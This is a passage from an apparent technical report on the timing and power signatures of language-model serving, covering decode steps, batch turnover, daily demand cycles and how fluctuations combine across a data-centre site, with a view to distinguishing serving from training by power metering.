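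Chips that serve different users can also run in lockstep. *Staggered Batch Scheduling* (2025) describes a design in which several groups of chips each run attention for their own requests but share one set of experts. All the groups must finish attention before the experts can start, so the slowest group holds up the rest. For timing purposes, the groups and their shared experts count as one replica.

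The lockstep also shows in power draw. *LLM-PowerTrace* divided the steepest one-second changes in the combined power of a tensor-parallel group by the sum of the same figure for each GPU. A ratio near 1 means that the GPUs' power draws rise and fall together. Across 19 runs on two or four GPUs, the median ratio was 0.93.

Separate replicas are not synchronized in this way. If one replica's steps take 9.0 ms and another's take 9.1 ms because it is serving one more long request, the first gets a full step ahead after about 90 steps, which takes less than a second.

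### How long a decode step takes

Memory speed usually limits the decode step. To produce the next tokens, the chips of an ordinary (dense) model must read all its weights from memory, along with the cached context of every request in the batch. They cannot finish before the memory has delivered these data, so

step time ≥ (weight bytes + cached-context bytes) / total memory bandwidth

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this as the lower limit for small batches.

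An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, and at its peak 16-bit speed it can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte and is used in two operations per request. A batch of 64 requests therefore needs 128 operations per byte of weights, which leaves the arithmetic units idle for part of the step. Above about 150 requests, arithmetic would become the limit for this part of the work. Batching doesn't help with the cached context in the same way, because each request has its own and the chips must read them all.

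The cache takes up, for each token,

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts one key and one value, and each head has its own set of these. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, the keys and values take about 0.33 megabytes per token.

Suppose an operator serves this model with 8-bit weights on eight H100s. The weights take up 70 gigabytes, and the chips together read 26.8 terabytes a second. With 8,192 tokens of context per request, the limits are:

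| Requests in the batch | Cached context | Minimum step time | Step frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly none | Close to 0 | 2.6 ms | 380 Hz |
| 16 | 43 GB | 4.2 ms | 240 Hz |
| 32 | 86 GB | 5.8 ms | 170 Hz |
| 64 | 172 GB | 9.0 ms | 110 Hz |

Each request adds about 0.1 ms to a step, so at full load a single arrival or departure shifts the frequency by roughly 1 Hz. Steps also lengthen when no requests arrive or leave, because every step adds 64 tokens to the cache. After 500 steps, a step takes about 0.4 ms longer.

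Real steps take longer than this limit, which leaves out the collectives, the software that schedules requests, and any time when reading and arithmetic fail to overlap. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study by Nvidia researchers of what hardware could achieve, use a fuller formula:

step time = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + exposed waiting time

They assume three collectives per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds on fewer than 16 chips, which adds only 0.05 ms over 80 layers. Current servers seem to be much slower. *flash-comm* (2026), a proposal for faster collectives, reports a profile of a representative workload in which all-reduces took 1.68 ms of a 14.73 ms step, or 11.4%. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found that communication could take 30–40% of the decoding time. If communication takes 11–40% of the step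 and doesn't overlap with other work, the 9 ms minimum becomes 10–15 ms, and the frequency falls to 67–100 Hz.

Higher-bandwidth links would help less than these shares suggest. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains that in fast serving, the delay before data arrive matters more than the amount of data. An 80-layer model incurs that delay 160 times per step, so each extra microsecond of delay adds 0.16 ms to the step.

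Measurements from commercial services are less direct. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed the timing of coding agents as their users experienced it. With OpenAI's Codex, the median decode speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000. If every step produced one token, the steps took about 13.5 and 18 ms. A longer cache should slow the steps, but the speeds varied widely at every input length, and scheduling and changes of model probably contributed.

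Many services may run slower steps than this, because large batches make better use of the chips. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives 50 to 100 ms per token as the usual production target for interactive use, which is 10 to 20 Hz at one token per step. Davies and colleagues calculate that if operators fill the memory with requests, each user gets 17 to 43 tokens a second, depending on the model and the number of chips.

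### What disturbs the rhythm

New prompts probably disturb the rhythm most. A server can pause decoding to process a prompt, or cut the prompt into chunks and add one to each decode step. *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of serving systems, models the ordinary step time as a function of batch size and average context, and adds the time needed to process the chunk. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a chunk of 512 tokens needs about 7.2 × 10¹³ operations, which take 23 ms on eight H100s at 40% of their peak speed. Reading the cache takes another 6 ms, so the 9 ms step grows to about 29 ms. A prompt of 8,192 tokens has sixteen such chunks, so the step frequency drops from 110 Hz to about 35 Hz for nearly half a second.

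Power rises during the same half-second. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports GPU power at 80–90% of the chip's rated maximum during prefill and 40–60% during decode. When a batch contains both kinds of work, power depends on the mixture. Measured power closely followed the number of active requests, rising sharply as requests arrived and dropping as they finished. These changes are slow enough for a facility meter to record, but they form a regular pattern only if requests arrive or finish regularly.

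Operators can run prefill and decode on different copies of the model, as *Optimizing Long-context LLM Serving via Fine-grained Sequence Parallelism* (2025) describes. Davies and colleagues note that DeepSeek uses ten times as many servers for decode as for prefill. The decode servers should have a steadier rhythm because they have no prompts to process. The prefill servers run one forward pass after another, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that this pattern may look periodic under sustained load.

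Speculative decoding lets a single step produce several tokens for a request. A small draft model, or some other cheap method, guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks the guesses in a single pass and keeps them up to the first mistake. One request may gain four tokens in a step while another gains one, which makes their finishing times harder to predict. The number of tokens a user receives per second also no longer matches the number of steps per second. If Codex's steps produced 2.5 tokens on average, for example, 74 tokens a second would mean about 30 steps a second.

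In a mixture-of-experts model, the text affects the step time because it determines how many tokens each expert receives. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) explains that the busiest expert sets the time for the whole layer. In the worst case, every token in the batch goes to the same experts. If a model has 256 experts and uses 8 per token, each of those 8 would receive 32 times the average number of tokens. The imbalance should matter less in a small decode batch, because the chips spend most of an expert's time reading its weights, which takes equally long for one token or five.

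Uneven expert load also seems to make power changes last longer. Wilkins and colleagues measured five dense models and two mixture-of-experts models. After accounting for the level of activity, they found that a dense model's power varied almost independently from one reading to the next, while variations in the mixture-of-experts models' power persisted. Kimpson and colleagues include a similar effect in their simulated serving load by slowly varying the strength of the decode noise, with a correlation time of about five seconds.

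Kimpson and colleagues' treatment of prompts looks less realistic. They add a prefill pulse lasting a tenth of a second once every 12.5 seconds on average. By comparison, *LLM-PowerTrace* includes a replay of steady traffic, averaging 5.1 requests a second, from a public log of user requests. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made the decode noise strong, but noise doesn't reproduce the shape or timing of real prefill pulses.

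### Batch turnover in measured power

LLM-PowerTrace is the best published source for comparing these ideas with measured power. It covers 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, and gives each run's settings and the power of each GPU every 100 ms. The main fine-tuning runs used four GPUs each, and the serving runs used one, two or four. Usually only one setting changed at a time, such as the model, the number of requests or the length of the answers, so that differences in power could be attributed to that setting.

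Ten readings a second are too few to resolve single decode steps, but they do show a slower cycle. In the standard serving test, a client program kept 32 requests in progress and made the model write exactly 512 tokens for each. The requests started together, so they also finished together, and 32 new ones took their places. The new prompts then caused a burst of prefill. The time between these replacements is the batch-turnover period, roughly

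batch-turnover period ≈ tokens per answer × decode step time

Dividing the measured period by 512 therefore gives a slightly high estimate of the step time, because the period also includes prefill. The table compares these estimates with the time the chips need just to read the weights, at two bytes per parameter.

| Model and chips | Turnover period | Turnover frequency | Estimated decode step | Time to read weights |
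|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one A100 | 26.4 s | 0.04 Hz | 52 ms | 31 ms |
| Qwen3-32B, four A100s | 9.7 s | 0.10 Hz | 19 ms | 7.8 ms |
| Qwen3-32B, one H200 | 11.1 s | 0.09 Hz | 22 ms | 13 ms |
| Qwen3-32B, four H200s | 4.2 s | 0.24 Hz | 8.2 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Qwen3-14B, four H200s | 2.5 s | 0.40 Hz | 4.9 ms | 1.5 ms |

The ratio of the estimated step time to the time for reading weights is about 1.6 on one chip and 2.4 to 3.3 on four. Four chips read the weights four times as fast as one, but they also have to communicate, and some of the software's work takes just as long as before. The memory limit is therefore a better guide to step time for small replicas than for large ones.

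The turnover can be easy to see in the power draw. Four A100s serving Qwen3-14B drew a steady 1.15 kilowatts, with a spike of about 400 watts at each turnover, every 5.3 seconds. The spike is about 35% of the steady draw, similar in size to the 30% drop in Ko and Zhu's model of a training step. On four H100s or H200s, Qwen3-14B caused only small ripples. Long prompts also hid the turnovers on a single H200, because they kept its power within a few percent of the maximum.

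This rhythm depends on answers of equal length. By the same reasoning as for jitter in training, a request will typically be half a cycle out of place after about six turnovers if answer lengths vary by 20%, and after one if they vary by 50%. The swing fades because each request drifts separately, whereas in training all the chips share the timing error and the whole cluster still swings together.

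The replay of steady user traffic is consistent with this. In that test, each response ended when the model produced an end token, so lengths varied. Two H200s serving Qwen3-32B stayed near their power limit for the whole run, with only a few brief dips. But a GPU that close to its limit has little room for a turnover spike, so the test can't separate the effect of varied lengths from that of heavy load.

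Spectral entropy is lower when power is more regular. In serving tests of the two smaller dense models on a single GPU, it averaged 0.41 on the H200, 0.53 on the H100 and 0.79 on the A100. Across several kinds of GPU, a mixture-of-experts model scored 0.74, while dense models scored 0.58 to 0.60. Serving with equal answers can therefore be fairly regular by this measure.

However, the score is an imperfect test for rhythm. Slow, irregular changes also give a low score, because they concentrate the fluctuation in a few low frequencies. Narrow spikes at perfectly regular intervals can give a high score, because they produce spectral lines at many multiples of the turnover frequency. This may partly explain the A100's high score.

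LLM-PowerTrace reports fine-tuning and serving in separate parts of its appendix and doesn't compare their entropy directly, but it does describe some differences. Continuous serving has none of the deep power drops that checkpoints cause in fine-tuning. Compared with older GPUs, the H100 and H200 had steeper power changes in fine-tuning but smoother power in serving.

The entropy scores are hard to compare directly because the fine-tuning runs used instantaneous power readings, while the serving runs used readings that the GPU had already smoothed, apparently over about a second. Smoothing removes fast fluctuations, which tends to lower the entropy and make serving look more regular than it is. The default fine-tuning run also saved a checkpoint after every four steps, far more often than a large training run would, and this added a strong rhythm to the trace. A fairer comparison would leave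 out the checkpoints and smooth the fine-tuning traces in the same way.

### Which serving rhythms overlap with training steps

Serving has three main rhythms, and their frequencies are far apart. The training examples discussed earlier had step frequencies from 0.05 to 2.4 Hz.

| Serving rhythm | Frequency | In the range of training steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer collectives | About 18,000 to 61,000 Hz in the 70-billion-parameter example | No |
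| Decode steps | About 10 to 400 Hz | No |
| Batch turnover | 0.04 to 0.4 Hz with 512-token answers | Yes |

Layer collectives also occur in training, where RPEG counts six per layer for each micro-batch, including those from repeating the forward pass to save memory. Suppose eight H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model on micro-batches of 8,192 tokens. At 40% utilisation, each micro-batch takes a little over a second and contains 480 all-reduces, or roughly 400 a second. A nearly empty server can run decode steps at the same frequency. A sensor close to the chip could therefore detect a rhythm of a few hundred hertz in either workload, and telling them apart would require other features.

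Decode steps are too fast to be mistaken for training steps, but a slow meter can make them appear slower. If a meter takes ten instantaneous readings a second, a power swing at 100.9 Hz produces the same readings as one at 0.9 Hz. A meter that averages the power between readings would remove most of this false signal. The signal would also be unlikely to stay at one frequency, since a 1% change in the length of the decode step moves it by about 1 Hz, the width of Ko and Zhu's whole range for training.

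Batch turnover is the serving rhythm most likely to be mistaken for training. With answers of only 128 tokens, requests in LLM-PowerTrace's tests took 1.7 seconds on average, a turnover frequency of about 0.6 Hz. Slower turnover can also resemble training because it produces spectral lines at multiples of its frequency. A period of 2.5 seconds gives lines at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 Hz, and the last two fall within Ko and Zhu's range.

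Kimpson and colleagues assume that decoding has no characteristic frequency, which is reasonable for a replica that serves many unrelated users. The assumption fails when a client sends requests in groups, asks for answers of equal length and waits for each group to finish before sending the next, as an offline job might. The resulting rhythm would appear across a whole site only if many replicas also started new batches at the same time.

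## How user demand changes the serving load

The number of requests that share a decode step depends on how often users send requests and how long the answers are. It changes over seconds, hours and days, and the site's power draw changes with it.

### Arrivals and active requests

An arrival process describes, usually in terms of probability, when requests reach a server. In the simplest kind, the Poisson process, a request is equally likely to arrive at any moment, whatever happened before. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. It is 1 for a Poisson process, 0 for requests at equal intervals and above 1 for requests that come in bursts.

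Real traffic is often burstier than a Poisson process. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, studied 3.54 billion requests to twelve models on Alibaba's cloud service over four months. No single distribution best fitted the gaps between requests for every model. Burstiness also changed within a week, with the largest model's traffic bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steadier by Thursday. Requests to a role-playing model, which usually come from people typing into chatbots, were not bursty on the day studied. Xiang and colleagues suspect that programs submitting requests in batches cause many of the bursts, and trace most of the irregularity to a few large clients.

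Arrivals affect step time and power through the active requests, which are the ones a server is working on at a given moment. Little's law gives their average number:

active requests = arrival rate × time in system

If ten requests arrive each second and each spends 2.6 seconds in the server, an average of 26 are active at once. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds whether requests arrive steadily or in bursts, as long as the server keeps up with demand.

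With a language model, the time in system itself depends on the number of active requests, because each one lengthens the decode step. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, the minimum step time was 2.6 ms plus about 0.1 ms for each request with 8,192 tokens of context. Suppose that answers are 500 tokens long and that other servers run prefill. A request then spends 500 × (2.6 + 0.1n) ms in the server, or 1.3 + 0.05n seconds, where n is the number of active requests. Putting this into Little's law, with λ for arrivals per second, gives

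n = 1.3λ / (1 − 0.05λ)

| Arrivals per second | Active requests | Decode step | Time in system | Data exchanged between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 3.5 ms | 1.7 s | 6.4 GB/s |
| 10 | 26 | 5.2 ms | 2.6 s | 13 GB/s |
| 14 | 61 | 8.7 ms | 4.3 s | 18 GB/s |

Arrivals rise by a factor of 2.8 from the first row to the last, but active requests rise by a factor of seven. The formula has no solution at 20 arrivals a second, but the chips' memory would fill up sooner, at about 18, and beyond that rate requests have to queue.

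Traffic inside the replica follows request arrivals more closely than the step time does. Each token adds about 16 kilobytes to each of 160 exchanges, so the amount of data is proportional to the number of tokens produced. As the batch grows, the exchanges become larger and less frequent, falling from about 46,000 a second in the first row to 18,000 in the last.

Answer lengths affect the rhythm of serving as well as its load. Xiang and colleagues found that an exponential distribution closely fits answer lengths in all but one of the workloads they examined. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution is 100% of its mean. Batch turnover should not develop a rhythm with such answer lengths, because the time an answer still needs does not depend on how long it already is, so requests leave a full batch at random moments. This supports the assumption that ordinary user traffic has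 no rhythm with a period near that of a training step.

### From active requests to power

A batch often contains both prefill and decode, so typical power levels for each are not enough to predict a server's power. Wilkins and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts it from the number of active requests and the change in that number since the last reading. A rise usually means that new prompts need prefill.

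The model first sorts a GPU's measured power into typical levels, usually eight to twelve. A small neural network then learns to predict the level from the two inputs. On recordings kept out of the training data, the predicted total energy was typically within 5% of the measured value for dense models. The error was about 11% for mixture-of-experts models, because their power also depends on which experts the text activates.

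*LLM-PowerTrace* fits a curve to the same relationship, using 253 serving runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters on one H200, with an average context of 512 tokens, the curve comes to

power = 121 + 604 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) watts

z = 1.47 + 0.75 ln(n/32) + 0.14 (ln(n/32))²

when at least one request is active. With no requests, the GPU draws 121 watts. The formula gives about 500 watts for one request, 610 for 32 and 690 for 128. The first request adds more power than the next 127 together, largely because the chip has to read all the weights from memory even for a single user. The curve's median error across the fitted runs was 2.7%.

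Power rose even less on an older chip. An A100 serving a 32-billion-parameter model went from about 350 to 400 watts as the limit on simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. Once a GPU reaches its power limit, further requests make users wait longer without raising its power.

A lightly loaded server can have larger power swings than a busy one, since it keeps moving between no requests and a few. LLM-PowerTrace tested this on H200s with Poisson arrivals at rates from 0.25 to 8 requests a second. Requests took 3.1 to 4.1 seconds on average. If requests barely slow one another down, a server with an average of n active requests has no requests for a fraction e⁻ⁿ of the time.

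| Arrivals per second | Average active requests | Share of time with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8–1.0 | 36–46% |
| 0.5 | 1.6–2.1 | 13–21% |
| 1 | 3.1–4.1 | 2–5% |
| 2 | 6–8 | 0.2% or less |
| 8 | 25–33 | Practically zero |

The power measurements are consistent with these estimates. The 5th percentile of power, the level that only 5% of readings fall below, stayed near idle at up to 0.5 requests a second and rose at higher rates. The 99th percentile of one-second changes in power was 410–490 watts at rates up to one request a second, but only 42–48 watts at four or more.

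The difference was larger still when LLM-PowerTrace replayed a steady stretch and a bursty stretch of the same user traffic log on two H200s. The steady stretch had a coefficient of variation of 2.1, and the middle 90% of power readings lay within a band of about 20 watts. The bursty stretch averaged 1.6 requests a second, with a coefficient of variation of 5.4. In the bursty replay, the two GPUs switched repeatedly between about 280 and 1,100 watts and spent one long period at their limit. The band widened to about 1,100 watts, and the steepest one-second changes reached 738 watts, compared with 35 watts in the steady replay.

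Burstiness does not account for all of this, since the bursty stretch also had less than a third of the traffic. But the test shows that serving can produce power swings deeper than the 30% drop in Ko and Zhu's model of a training step, although these swings do not repeat regularly as training steps do.

### A simulated day at a 240-server site

Wilkins and colleagues used their model to simulate 24 hours in a data hall with 240 servers, each running Llama 3.1 70B on eight A100s. The demand came from a log of coding requests recorded by Microsoft's Azure cloud service on 16 May 2024. Each server replayed the log with its own random time shift, so that bursts would not coincide. They added a constant kilowatt per server for processors, storage and networking, and multiplied the total by 1.3 to cover cooling and electrical losses.

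Site power averaged 0.63 MW and peaked at 0.75 MW during the afternoon surge. The largest change within 15 minutes was 0.11 MW, or 15% of the peak. A training job that filled the same site and cut its power by 30% in every step would change site power by twice as much in about a second. The profile comes from one day of one coding service, so the exact values may not apply to other sites.

The power curve had the same broad daily shape as the demand but was not proportional to it, partly because much of the power does not depend on demand. The constant kilowatt per server comes to 0.31 MW for the site. LLM-PowerTrace measured about 73 watts for an idle A100 with a model loaded, which would add 0.18 MW here. The site would therefore draw about 0.49 MW, or 65% of its peak, with no requests. The part that does depend on demand rises steeply with the first few active requests and then flattens,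 so power differs little between a busy hour and a very busy one.

Queues also delay the load, so power can stay at its maximum well after demand has fallen. Suppose a site can finish 10 requests a second, and 15 a second arrive for ten minutes, leaving 3,000 waiting. If arrivals then fall to 8 a second, the queue shrinks by only 2 a second and takes 25 minutes to clear. The ten-minute burst has kept the servers at full power for 35 minutes.

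The work per request also changes through the day. For one of Alibaba's general-purpose models, Xiang and colleagues found that the average prompt was 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, while the average answer was 18% shorter. Afternoon requests therefore needed more prefill and less decoding on average. Across the workloads they compared, the average prompt length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day and the average answer length by up to 1.46. A verifier therefore can't calculate the load correctly from the number of requests per hour alone, even with a perfect power model.

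### Daily and weekly demand in production

Demand also follows a daily cycle in longer records. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a log of 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on one commercial platform, from April 2025 to April 2026. Throughout the year, traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening by Coordinated Universal Time, especially on weekdays, and lower at night and at weekends. Alibaba's traffic also peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning, with the largest swings in code completion.

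Demand also changes over months, alongside the daily cycle. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests rose to a peak in late summer and autumn and then declined. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred, while prompt length stayed about the same. A record of a site's normal load in one season may therefore be a poor guide to its load in the next.

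Both studies counted requests and tokens but did not measure power. Nixon and colleagues also examined how many copies of one popular DeepSeek model were running over two months. The number of copies followed the tokens processed per hour more closely than it followed the number of requests. This is autoscaling, in which the operator adds copies when there is more work and removes them when there is less.

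Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* (2025) reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, the company ran its V3 and R1 service on an average of 226.75 servers and at most 278, each with eight H800 GPUs, over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's explanation that it serves from all its servers during the busy daytime and moves some of them to research and training at night.

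The peak and the average limit what the hourly curve could have been, but they don't determine it. If DeepSeek had kept all 278 servers on user requests for 16 hours, it would have used an average of about 124 during the other eight. That would have left about 154 servers, or 1,200 GPUs, for other work each night.

### Whether a daily cycle means serving

If a site's load rises and falls with users' waking hours, some of it probably comes from serving, because training runs at nearly the same pace day and night. The evidence is stronger if the load also drops at weekends. Cooling can also cause a daily cycle, because it needs more power on warm afternoons whatever the chips are doing, but the weather has no weekly cycle.

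A daily cycle is much weaker evidence about the rest of the load. Suppose that a fifth of the servers in Wilkins and colleagues' simulation trained a model around the clock at their rated power, and the others served a fifth fewer users. The site's peak would rise from 0.75 to about 0.84 MW, and its minimum with no requests would rise from about 0.49 to 0.63 MW. The minimum would then be 75% of the peak instead of 65%. A verifier could hardly treat that as suspicious, because having more users at night would also raise the minimum relative to the peak. Serving sites draw a lot of power even without requests, so a high minimum is normal and could include a training run.

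Switching chips to training at night more directly undermines the conclusion that a site with a daily cycle is only serving models. DeepSeek has reported doing this, so a verifier who correctly identified serving from the daily cycle in its traffic could still have missed the training. Total power at such a site might fall, stay level or rise at night, since training can keep a chip busier than sparse requests do.

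If a training run uses only the servers freed at night, the operator has to stop it every morning and resume it from a checkpoint in the evening. Its step time may also change from night to night with the number of free servers. A verifier looking for the training step would do best to analyse the night-time data separately, because a spectrum computed over the whole day would mix hours with and without training.

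### Whether a flat load means training

The opposite inference, from a flat load to training, has even more exceptions. The simplest is a site whose servers stay full. In the steady replay from LLM-PowerTrace, the power draw of two GPUs varied by only about 20 watts while they answered real users' prompts. An operator with fewer chips than its users need at the busiest hour could keep those chips near their limit for much of the day. Partly full servers can also produce a nearly flat load. The A100 in the concurrency test drew nearly as much power with one request as with 256, so a site of such servers would show only a shallow daily cycle if each replica had at least one request to process throughout the night.

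Routing requests between continents can flatten the load too. Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) analysed a public log of chatbot conversations for *SkyLB*, a design for sharing requests between regions. Within each of five regions, the load varied by a factor of between 2.88 and 32.64 over the day. The combined load varied by a factor of only 1.29, because it is afternoon in some regions when it is night in others. Sending a request to another region adds a delay of up to 0.2 seconds, which is tolerable because answers take seconds to produce. Xia and colleagues calculate that planning for the combined peak would cut the cost of reserved chips by 40.5%.

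These figures describe requests. A single site's load would be as flat as the combined load only if the operator spread all requests evenly across sites. SkyLB serves users in their own region while that region has capacity and sends only the overflow elsewhere. A site would then keep a local daily cycle, though overflow from other regions could raise its load for part of the night. A verifier could ask for the routing rules, or compare meter readings from several sites, to find out how the operator distributes requests.

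The effect of autoscaling on a site's power draw depends on what happens to the chips it frees. If the operator of the 240-server site switched off half the servers at night, the fixed load would fall by about 0.25 MW and the daily cycle would deepen. Leaving them idle would save little power. If the operator gave them to other jobs, the cycle could disappear from the site's total power draw but remain obvious in the serving traffic.

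Some of those other jobs may also be serving. Requests that can wait, such as summarising a large archive, can run whenever chips are free. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reported that DeepSeek offered a night-time discount, which gave customers a reason to move such work out of the busy hours. Wilkins and colleagues also mention deferring requests as a way to reshape a site's load, but they leave the question of how much could be deferred to future studies. With enough queued work, an operator could keep every replica full all night, and the load would then be flat without any training.

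Agents, programs that use a model repeatedly to carry out a task, might also weaken the daily cycle, because they can keep working while their users sleep. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of the repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, which suggests that software sent many of them. The gaps between a user's requests also grew shorter towards early 2026, which the authors think may be partly due to more use of agents. Yet the daily and weekly pattern persisted on their platform throughout the year. Many agents probably start when someone gives them a task and finish soon afterwards, so their load would still follow working hours.

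Treating a flat load as a sign of training assumes that training is flatter than it often is. A large synchronous run can stop for up to ten minutes after a failure, which would show as a clear dip even on a meter that averages over 15 minutes. A load with no dips for a week could fit a serving site with a steady supply of work better than a training run on 100,000 GPUs.

A verifier could learn more from the daily cycle if the operator also supplied a log of requests and their lengths. The verifier could feed the log into a power model like that of Wilkins and colleagues and compare the predicted power with the meter readings for each hour. Training at night would then appear as measured power above the prediction.

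The power model would have to be very accurate for this to work at a large site. Random errors for single servers tend to cancel in the total, as Wilkins and colleagues point out, but a systematic error does not. At a 100 MW site, a systematic error of 5% is 5 MW. That could power nearly 4,000 H100s in training, assuming that each eight-GPU server draws 7.9 kW, as Latif and colleagues measured, and that cooling and losses add 30%. The operator could also pad the log with requests that no user sent, so the verifier would need an independent check, such as a count of the traffic entering and leaving the site.

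## What remains when thousands of machines are added together

Random errors for single servers tend to cancel in a site's total, as do random changes in their power, but changes that happen on all the machines at once add up in full. A facility meter records only the total, so a timing pattern shows there only if many machines share it.

### Two rules of addition

Suppose the power of two chips varies around an average. At a given moment, one chip is x watts above its average and the other is y watts above its own, with negative values meaning below. Each varies with a standard deviation of s, so x² and y² both average s² over time. Together the chips are x + y watts above average, and the square of that is

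x² + y² + 2xy

The last term depends on timing. If the chips rise and fall together, x always equals y and the expression averages 4s², so the total has a standard deviation of 2s. If they vary independently, positive and negative values of xy cancel over time, so the expression averages 2s² and the standard deviation is about 1.4s.

The same reasoning works for any number of chips. If each chip fluctuates by s, the total for N chips in lockstep fluctuates by N × s, which is coherent addition, and the total for N independent chips fluctuates by √N × s. For 10,000 chips, that is 10,000 × s in lockstep and 100 × s if they are independent.

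Real machines often fall between the two. Their correlation, ρ, is the average of xy divided by s². It is 1 for machines in lockstep and 0 for independent ones. With M replicas, the squared total contains M squares and M(M − 1) cross terms, each averaging ρs², so

fluctuation of the total = s × √(M[1 + (M − 1)ρ])

A small correlation can matter a great deal because there are so many cross terms. Once M is much larger than 1/ρ, the fluctuation approaches √ρ × M × s. It then grows in proportion to M, as it does for machines in lockstep, but is only √ρ times as large, which is a tenth when ρ = 0.01.

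### The same 16,000 chips, used in different ways

Suppose a site has 16,000 chips, and the power of each fluctuates with a standard deviation of 200 watts. If all of them work on one training run, the site's power fluctuates by 16,000 × 200 watts, or 3.2 megawatts. If they serve a model in replicas of eight chips, the chips within a replica fluctuate together by 1.6 kilowatts. The 2,000 replicas fluctuate independently, so the site's power fluctuates by 1.6 × √2,000, or about 72 kilowatts.

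| Use of the 16,000 chips | Fluctuation of one unit | Fluctuation of the site | Training is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 3.2 MW | 3.2 MW | – |
| 2,000 independent replicas of 8 chips | 1.6 kW | 72 kW | 45 times |
| 125 independent replicas of 128 chips | 25.6 kW | 286 kW | 11 times |
| 50 independent replicas of 320 chips | 64 kW | 453 kW | 7 times |
| 2,000 replicas of 8 chips, ρ = 0.01 | 1.6 kW | 328 kW | 10 times |

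If serving replicas are independent, training fluctuates more than serving by a factor of the square root of the number of replicas. Larger replicas narrow the gap because more of the chips wait for one another, which leaves fewer independent units whose fluctuations can cancel. A single replica that filled the site would fluctuate as much as a training run. The 128-chip row is realistic for mixture-of-experts models, since Huawei's tests split the experts 128 ways.

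The example treats every chip alike and assumes a chip's power fluctuates as much in serving as in training. The 200 watts is a round number. A chip that draws 700 watts and drops by 30% for 30% of each step has a standard deviation of about 96 watts, which would halve the training fluctuation in megawatts. A lightly loaded server can fluctuate more than this as requests come and go, and the gap between training and serving would shrink in proportion. The example also assumes the chips within a replica move in perfect lockstep, which is close to the 0.93 ratio LLM-PowerTrace measured for the steepest changes.

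Lockstep in training is not exact either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, an account of a Meta site, reports that the power peaks of different GPUs and racks are milliseconds apart even in synchronous training. If these offsets follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, a swing at frequency f keeps this share of its size in the total:

e^(−(2πfτ)²/2)

Timing offsets of 10 ms between machines would reduce a 1 Hz power swing by only 0.2% but a 30 Hz swing by 83%. The swing from each training step should therefore reach the site's meter almost intact, while faster patterns mostly cancel. This cancellation may affect the 5 to 30 Hz fluctuations that *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* describes within the high-power phase of a training step.

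The standard deviation also doesn't show how the fluctuation is distributed over frequency. Suppose the 72 kW from independent replicas is spread evenly from 0.1 to 4 Hz, the band that Kimpson and colleagues use for decode noise. Only around 2 kW would fall in a band 0.003 Hz wide, the resolution of a five-minute record. A very regular training run would put most of its 3.2 MW into one such band and a few others at multiples of its frequency. Jitter spreads the fluctuation over more bands, so real runs would stand out less than this.

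### From one server to a whole site

Wilkins and colleagues simulated a day of serving at a site with 240 servers and reported the variability of power at several levels, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average. It fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the site, which they consider consistent with adding up largely independent sources.

Variability falls much less than it would if the servers were fully independent. By the square-root rule, 240 independent servers would have a variability of 0.583 / √240, or 0.038, but the site's figure is more than three times as high. An average correlation of about 0.043 between servers would account for the difference. Wilkins and colleagues arranged four servers in a rack and six racks in a row, so the same formula gives the expected values at each level.

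| Level | Servers | If fully independent | If ρ = 0.043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Rack | 4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Row | 24 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Site | 240 | 0.038 | 0.127 |

Correlation makes little difference within a rack, where each server's own fluctuations dominate. At the site level, those fluctuations mostly cancel out, and more than 90% of the remaining variance is shared.

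Most of the shared part must come from the daily pattern of demand. The random time shifts between the servers' request streams were evidently large enough to separate bursts but too small to cancel that pattern.

The difference in time resolution cannot explain the excess. Wilkins and colleagues show the single server at quarter-second intervals and the site at 15-minute intervals, so each site value is the average of 3,600 quarter-second values. If they calculated the site's variability from these averages, the averaging had already removed most of the fast variation. The independent part would then be smaller than 0.038, and shared demand would account for more of the total.

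The constant kilowatt added per server for other equipment may also affect the comparison, because it raises the average without adding any variation. The site's average of 0.63 MW works out at about 2 kilowatts per server before cooling and losses, and half of that is constant. If 0.583 describes only the GPUs while 0.127 includes the constant load, a server's variability with that load included is about 0.29. The site's variability would then be 0.019 if the servers were independent, and a correlation of about 0.18 between servers would be needed to produce the observed 0.127. Either way, the servers were far from independent over a whole day.

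Another result from the simulation supports this. Power peaked at about 250 kilowatts in a row of 23 racks, or 10.9 kilowatts per rack, and at about 580 kilowatts with 57 racks, or 10.2 per rack. More than doubling the number of racks lowered the peak per rack by only 6%, so most of the possible cancellation had already happened, and the remaining peak was one that the racks shared.

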